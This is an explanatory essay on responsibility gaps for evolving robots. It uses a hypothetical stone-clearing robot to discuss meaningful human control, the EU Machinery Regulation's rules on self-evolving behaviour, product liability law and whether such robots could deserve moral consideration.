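Suppose a company evolves robots to clear stones from farmland. Nadia writes the fitness function, which is the weight of stones a robot collects in an hour. Tom runs the facility that builds the robots and tests them in a field of loose stones. Ruth releases them on farms. For nine generations the robots collect loose stones, but in the tenth a mutation produces a stronger gripper, and one robot pulls down a neighbour's garden wall.

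Maternowska describes four kinds of responsibility gap that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished in 2021. All four could occur here:

| Responsibility | Gap in the example |
|---|---|
| accepting blame for the harm | nobody intended or expected the robot to attack a wall |
| explaining the harm to the person affected | nobody can tell the neighbour how the controller produced this behaviour |
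| explaining it to the public | the records belong to a private company |
| preventing harm in future | Nadia, Tom and Ruth each think it is somebody else's job |

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" of an autonomous system, which includes the organisation around the machine as well as the machine itself. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to people's interests and values. The tracing condition requires that its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands both how the system works and its moral significance. Eiben and colleagues add that people should be able to monitor the process as it happens.

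The stone-clearing project fails the tracking condition, because the neighbour's interest in keeping the wall had no effect on the score, the tests or the release. It also fails the tracing condition, because Nadia, Tom and Ruth could foresee the accident only by pooling what they know. Nadia knows that the score rewards any stone, wherever it comes from, but has never visited the farms. Tom knows that the new gripper is stronger, and Ruth knows that there are walls nearby.

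The company could correct this without understanding the evolved controller. One person could review each generation and ask what else the robots might treat as loose stones. Tom could then build a wall in the test field.

Eiben and colleagues think that central reproduction and better forecasts would do much to satisfy the tracking condition. They consider the tracing condition harder to satisfy because nobody yet understands well enough how robots evolve. They also question how far the designers of the genetic code and the mutation operators can be responsible for effects several generations later. But the number of generations probably matters less than what people do between them. If Tom approves each of ten generations, he decides ten times to continue, whereas in embodied evolution nobody makes that decision after the robots start work.

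The conditions don't cover every accident. Suppose Tom did build a wall, the robots left it alone in 3,000 trials, and one of them later pulled down the neighbour's wall anyway. The neighbour would need a new wall, but it would be hard to blame Nadia, Tom or Ruth, because the company would have met both conditions about as well as anyone could.

### The view that there is no gap

On another view there is no gap, because whoever runs an evolutionary process is responsible for what it produces. The company chose to let chance vary the designs, earned money from the robots and could have stopped after any generation. Similarly, under English law, a farmer whose cattle stray and trample a neighbour's garden usually has to pay for the damage, even if the farmer was not careless.

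This is convincing about who pays but less convincing about blame, since a person can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. It also assumes that someone identifiable runs the process. If robots from three companies exchange controllers while they work, a harmful behaviour might combine parts from all three. A company might also have closed by the time its robots' descendants cause damage.

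Gaps in blame are also older than learning machines. Maternowska points out that corporations and bureaucracies have long produced them, because so many people contribute to a decision that no one seems responsible for the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In the wall example, mutation produced the stronger gripper, but the division of work between Nadia, Tom and Ruth explains why nobody saw what it could do.

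### What EU machinery law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and will apply from 20 January 2027. It will also apply in Northern Ireland from that date, according to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body, and two of them concern "self-evolving behaviour". One covers safety components that have such behaviour, use machine learning and perform a safety function. The other covers machines with such systems built in, but the outside body assesses only those systems.

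A safety function is a protective function whose failure could increase a risk. If the stone-clearing robot uses a self-evolving system to detect people and stop, an outside body must assess that system. The controller that chooses which stones to pick up needs no outside assessment if it has no protective role, however strangely it works.

Further duties apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with some autonomy, whether or not they need outside assessment. They would raise particular difficulties for evolving robots:

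| What the manufacturer must do | Difficulty with evolving robots |
|---|---|
| keep the machine within its defined task and movement space | "clear stones" may include a wall unless somebody defines the task more narrowly |
| enable recording of safety systems' decisions, with the data kept for a year | if each generation takes seven weeks, the first generation's data may be gone before the tenth appears |
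| make it possible to correct the machine at all times | correcting one robot does not correct relatives that inherited the same fault |
| where relevant, have the machine communicate what it is going to do and why | nobody may know why an evolved controller acts as it does |

The recording duty is also narrower than the mandatory data recorder that Eiben and colleagues propose. The duty covers only decisions by software that performs a safety function, so the robot might have no record of why it gripped the wall.

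Manufacturers must also prevent changes to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. Their risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. Together these requirements seem to forbid releasing a robot whose controller can mutate without restriction. A manufacturer might still allow some mutation if something outside the controller, such as a speed limiter, kept every possible change harmless.

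The regulation doesn't cover machines built specially for research and temporary use in laboratories, so most of today's evolving robots are exempt. It also exempts machines designed specially for military or police purposes, so an army that bred robots for lethality, as Boudry and Friederich imagine, would not have to meet these requirements.

### Offspring and modified robots

These rules suit a machine that changes during its lifetime better than a population whose members differ from their parents. Each newly built robot is a new product. A company that builds robots for its own use counts as their manufacturer, so it can't avoid the requirements by not selling the robots. If a facility builds ten different robots a day, someone has to show each day that ten different designs are safe.

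A person who makes a "substantial modification" to an existing machine has to assess it again and takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a danger that requires new protective measures. A manufacturer that releases evolving robots plans for them to change but does not plan each change, so it is unclear whether a particular change counts as planned. If a robot replaces its controller with one from a passing robot, it is also unclear who made the modification. Such cases could create a responsibility gap in law as well.

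### Changes made in 2026

In July 2026 the European Union (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept the self-evolving categories and the January 2027 date but changed how the regulation relates to the EU's AI Act.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight and record-keeping, will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The new requirements must also reflect the Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which could matter more than any test before release for robots that change in use.

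Manufacturers can show that they meet the regulation's requirements by following technical standards that the EU recognises, but they may use other methods. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, is of limited help because its 2025 edition excludes robots used underwater or in space, two of the settings where Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to be useful.

### Evolved designs that no longer change

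Evolution usually ends before anyone uses the robot, and the controller then stays fixed. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether such a fixed design needs outside assessment when it performs a safety function.

Intertek (2025) argues that the regulation covers systems that adapted during training even if their parameters are now fixed, because their behaviour still came from an adaptive process and may be hard to predict. But Intertek sells testing services, so it has an interest in a broad reading, and it names no court or official body that agrees.

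The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) support the opposite reading more strongly. One states that the rules on outside assessment should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen controller can no longer learn or evolve, so it appears to be exempt.

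The exemption is uncertain, because nobody programmed an evolved controller in the ordinary sense. Another recital justifies outside assessment partly by the opacity of self-evolving systems, and freezing a design doesn't make it easier to understand. It is also debatable whether evolution counts as one of the "machine learning approaches" that the regulation mentions. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours exempting frozen designs, although the reasons for the rule are better served by including them.

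The Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation that may help. IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation* reports that an expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but that the drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full approval in October. The guide will not be legally binding. A manufacturer that freezes a design must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements, even if it is allowed to assess the machine itself.

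### Paying for the damage

Compensation depends much less on whether a robot counts as self-evolving. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, even if they were not at fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under EU law, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release affects the product. According to one recital, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and this behaviour causes harm. EU law therefore comes close to the view that there is no gap in responsibility for compensation.

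The neighbour would still have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the neighbour shows that it is likely. A company therefore gains little legal protection by selling a robot that nobody can explain.

Manufacturers can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although individual countries may remove this defence. The company could not rely on it just by showing that its own 3,000 trials missed the fault. In the original example the defence would almost certainly fail, because a single wall in the test field could have revealed the fault.

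The directive would cover the neighbour's garden wall, but not property used only for professional purposes. If the robot had pulled down a wall on another farm, that farmer would probably have to claim under other national rules, which may require proof that somebody was careless.

### Could evolving robots be owed protection?

Eiben and colleagues also raise the opposite concern, that people might owe something to the robots. They give two reasons why people could come to see an evolving population as a species that deserves moral consideration: the robots reproduce, which biologists treat as a mark of life, and they are products of evolution as well as human design. Neither reason is strong by itself, because bacteria also reproduce and evolve, and few people object to killing them. Most people care about dogs and whales because these animals can suffer, and nothing suggests that the evolved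 robots built so far can. If later robots gave better grounds for concern, people could avoid part of the conflict by using a freeze switch instead of a kill switch.
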